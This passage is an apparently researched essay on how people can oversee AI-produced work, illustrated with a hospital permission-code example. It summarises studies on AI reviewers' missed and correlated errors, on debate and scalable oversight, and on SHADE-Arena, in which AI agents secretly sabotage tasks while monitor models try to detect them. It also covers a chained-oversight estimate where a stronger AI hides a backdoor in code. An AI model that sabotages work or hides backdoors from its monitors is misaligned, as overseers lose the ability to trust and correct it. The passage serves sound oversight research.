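*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested AI models as reviewers on 83 published research papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of the errors. Only about one in 16 of the problems it reported matched a known error, although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had acknowledged. Newer models are much stronger and would probably do better.

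Detecting deliberate sabotage may be easier. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues had AI agents secretly carry out a harmful task alongside their assigned one, while other models monitored them. The best monitor would have rated a random sabotaged record as more suspicious than a random honest one 87% of the time. That is good enough to help decide which work a person should look at first, but not for the monitor to approve work on its own.

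A second reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, both will miss 12% (0.2 × 0.6), three times as many.

Models seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random errors would match about a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam questions, so the figure doesn't show how often an AI reviewer would overlook another model's faulty code. It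 is still a reason for the hospital not to assume that a reviewer bought from a second company will make errors independently of the model whose work it checks.

AI reviewers can also produce warnings that nobody knows how to judge. The mathematician in ACS asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the October release. The reply was that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination" and that nobody should cite it without a full expert audit. Only someone able to check the proof, or its Lean version, could tell whether the reviewer or the author was wrong.

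The hospital can test its own AI reviewer by planting faults in changes and counting how many the reviewer reports. Bodkin and colleagues describe a tougher version for AI laboratories, called oversight red-teaming, in which a laboratory has an AI system try to sabotage the laboratory's research to see whether the usual checks catch it. Someone still has to choose faults like the ones they worry about, which takes some understanding of the work.

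### Making mistakes reversible

If people can easily undo a mistake, they have less need to understand the work beforehand. The hospital could keep the old permission code ready to restore and try the new code on one ward first. If pharmacists open 30 records per ward each day and someone notices a fault after five days, pharmacists will have opened 150 records under the faulty rule, compared with 6,000 if all 40 wards had used it.

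But the limit only reduces the harm, because restoring the code doesn't undo what pharmacists have already read. Limiting the harm also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and a pharmacist who can suddenly open extra notes may assume this is intentional and say nothing.

OpenAI's mathematics release was easier to reverse. The company withdrew the faulty manuscripts within a day, and it records corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. People lost some time, but nobody was physically hurt. Even so, one mistake undermined two other manuscripts that depended on it. Leech and colleagues point out that the release's proof about solving equations in fractions depends on two of its other new results, which nobody had confirmed. The longer people build on unchecked work, the more they will have to undo if it is wrong.

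In the robotics example by Barrett and colleagues, the safety case relied partly on the company being able to take the system down. They objected that this could happen too late, because responding to a detected problem takes time, the AI may become more capable in the meantime, and some of its code may already be in products that customers are using.

### Supervising systems that outperform people

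Some AI researchers expect that AI will eventually do work that no person could understand in time to supervise it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help people supervise such systems anyway. Bodkin and colleagues trace the idea to 2016, when the problem was how to make good use of limited human attention. They argue that the amount of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

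One possible check is a debate between AI models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. Two copies of an AI model that had the story's text argued for opposite answers, using quotations from it. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. They could judge the answers without knowing the whole story because each model could win by exposing the other's mistakes, and software confirmed that the quotations were real.

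The method has done less well on other tasks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for one answer. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had read something that the judge had not, but the results were mixed on tasks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A permission change is more like those tasks, because the engineer can see all the code and the difficulty is working out what it does.

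In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often people could successfully oversee a strong AI system by using a chain of AI systems, each supervising a slightly stronger one. If the strongest system would beat the first overseer in about ten of every eleven games, the chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the stronger system was trying to hide a backdoor in computer code. These estimates come from simple games between models, so the percentages may not apply to real work, but they suggest that oversight that works in one kind of task could fail badly in another.

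As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight method in production. A laboratory that wants to release a model this year therefore can't cite scalable oversight as a proven replacement for staff who understand their work.

### Writing down what one takes on trust

A decision-maker who uses any of these checks is trusting something they don't fully understand. Barrett and colleagues would have them disclose this in the Personal Understanding Statement by labeling each part of the case "direct grasp" if they can reconstruct and defend it themselves, or "warranted deference" if they rely on other people's understanding and can justify doing so.

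The decision-maker also rates how well they understand each item in the statement's register of gaps (not at all, its role only, partially or fully). Barrett and colleagues call a gap that doesn't affect the decision "felicitous ignorance". In the hospital example, the director's register might include these invented entries.

| Item | How well the director grasps it | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What the director does |
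| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the agent's AI model works inside | Not at all | No, because the hospital compares permissions whichever agent wrote the code | Records the gap |
| The program that compares permissions | Its role only | Yes | Trusts the security engineer who wrote it, because it found 19 of 20 planted faults |
| Whether the comparison includes staff with no ward | Partially | Yes | Finds out before deciding |

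The director also records any unease about the case, which is meant to prompt a search for an awkward fact that someone has played down. If the unease remains after the search, it counts as an objection to the decision.

The second entry in the table works because the security engineer can explain the program. If an agent wrote it and the engineer merely accepted it, the director would be trusting a person who was trusting an AI. "Warranted deference" means trusting other people's understanding, so the director would need a different reason to trust the program, such as evidence from the planted faults. That evidence might be enough, but the director would have to understand it directly, including whether the planted faults were like the ones that really happen and whether the agent knew which code they were in.

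An auditor could use the register to trace who trusted whom and find out whether anyone at the end of the chain could explain the work or the evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues add that it is useful in itself to learn that nobody can understand a very advanced AI system. If a decision depends on understanding the system, that finding may be a reason not to go ahead.

### When understanding the goal, limits and evidence could be enough

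The mathematician who uses the theorem about the zeta function needs to understand only the nine-line statement, the definitions it uses and what Lean can guarantee. The 199 pages matter only if they want to build on the argument.

The hospital engineer is somewhere in the middle. They could rely on the full comparison of permissions to approve the agent's change if they know what each role should be able to see, which cases the comparison leaves out, and what irreversible harm a leak would cause. They might not need to follow every line of the code. If they are also on call at night, they need to know enough to limit the damage when restoring the old version doesn't fix the problem.

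A person planning an experiment with a dangerous pathogen can rely on far fewer of these checks. They can't run every case first, prove that the plan is safe or recall a pathogen that has escaped. They could leave the details of a measuring instrument to a colleague, but would need to understand each step that affects containment. At the laboratory with the rewritten filter, the team can't define a good training document precisely enough to prove that the filter works, and signs of a mistake may appear only after the model has finished training. Until someone finds a better way to check such work, the team needs to understand most of it.
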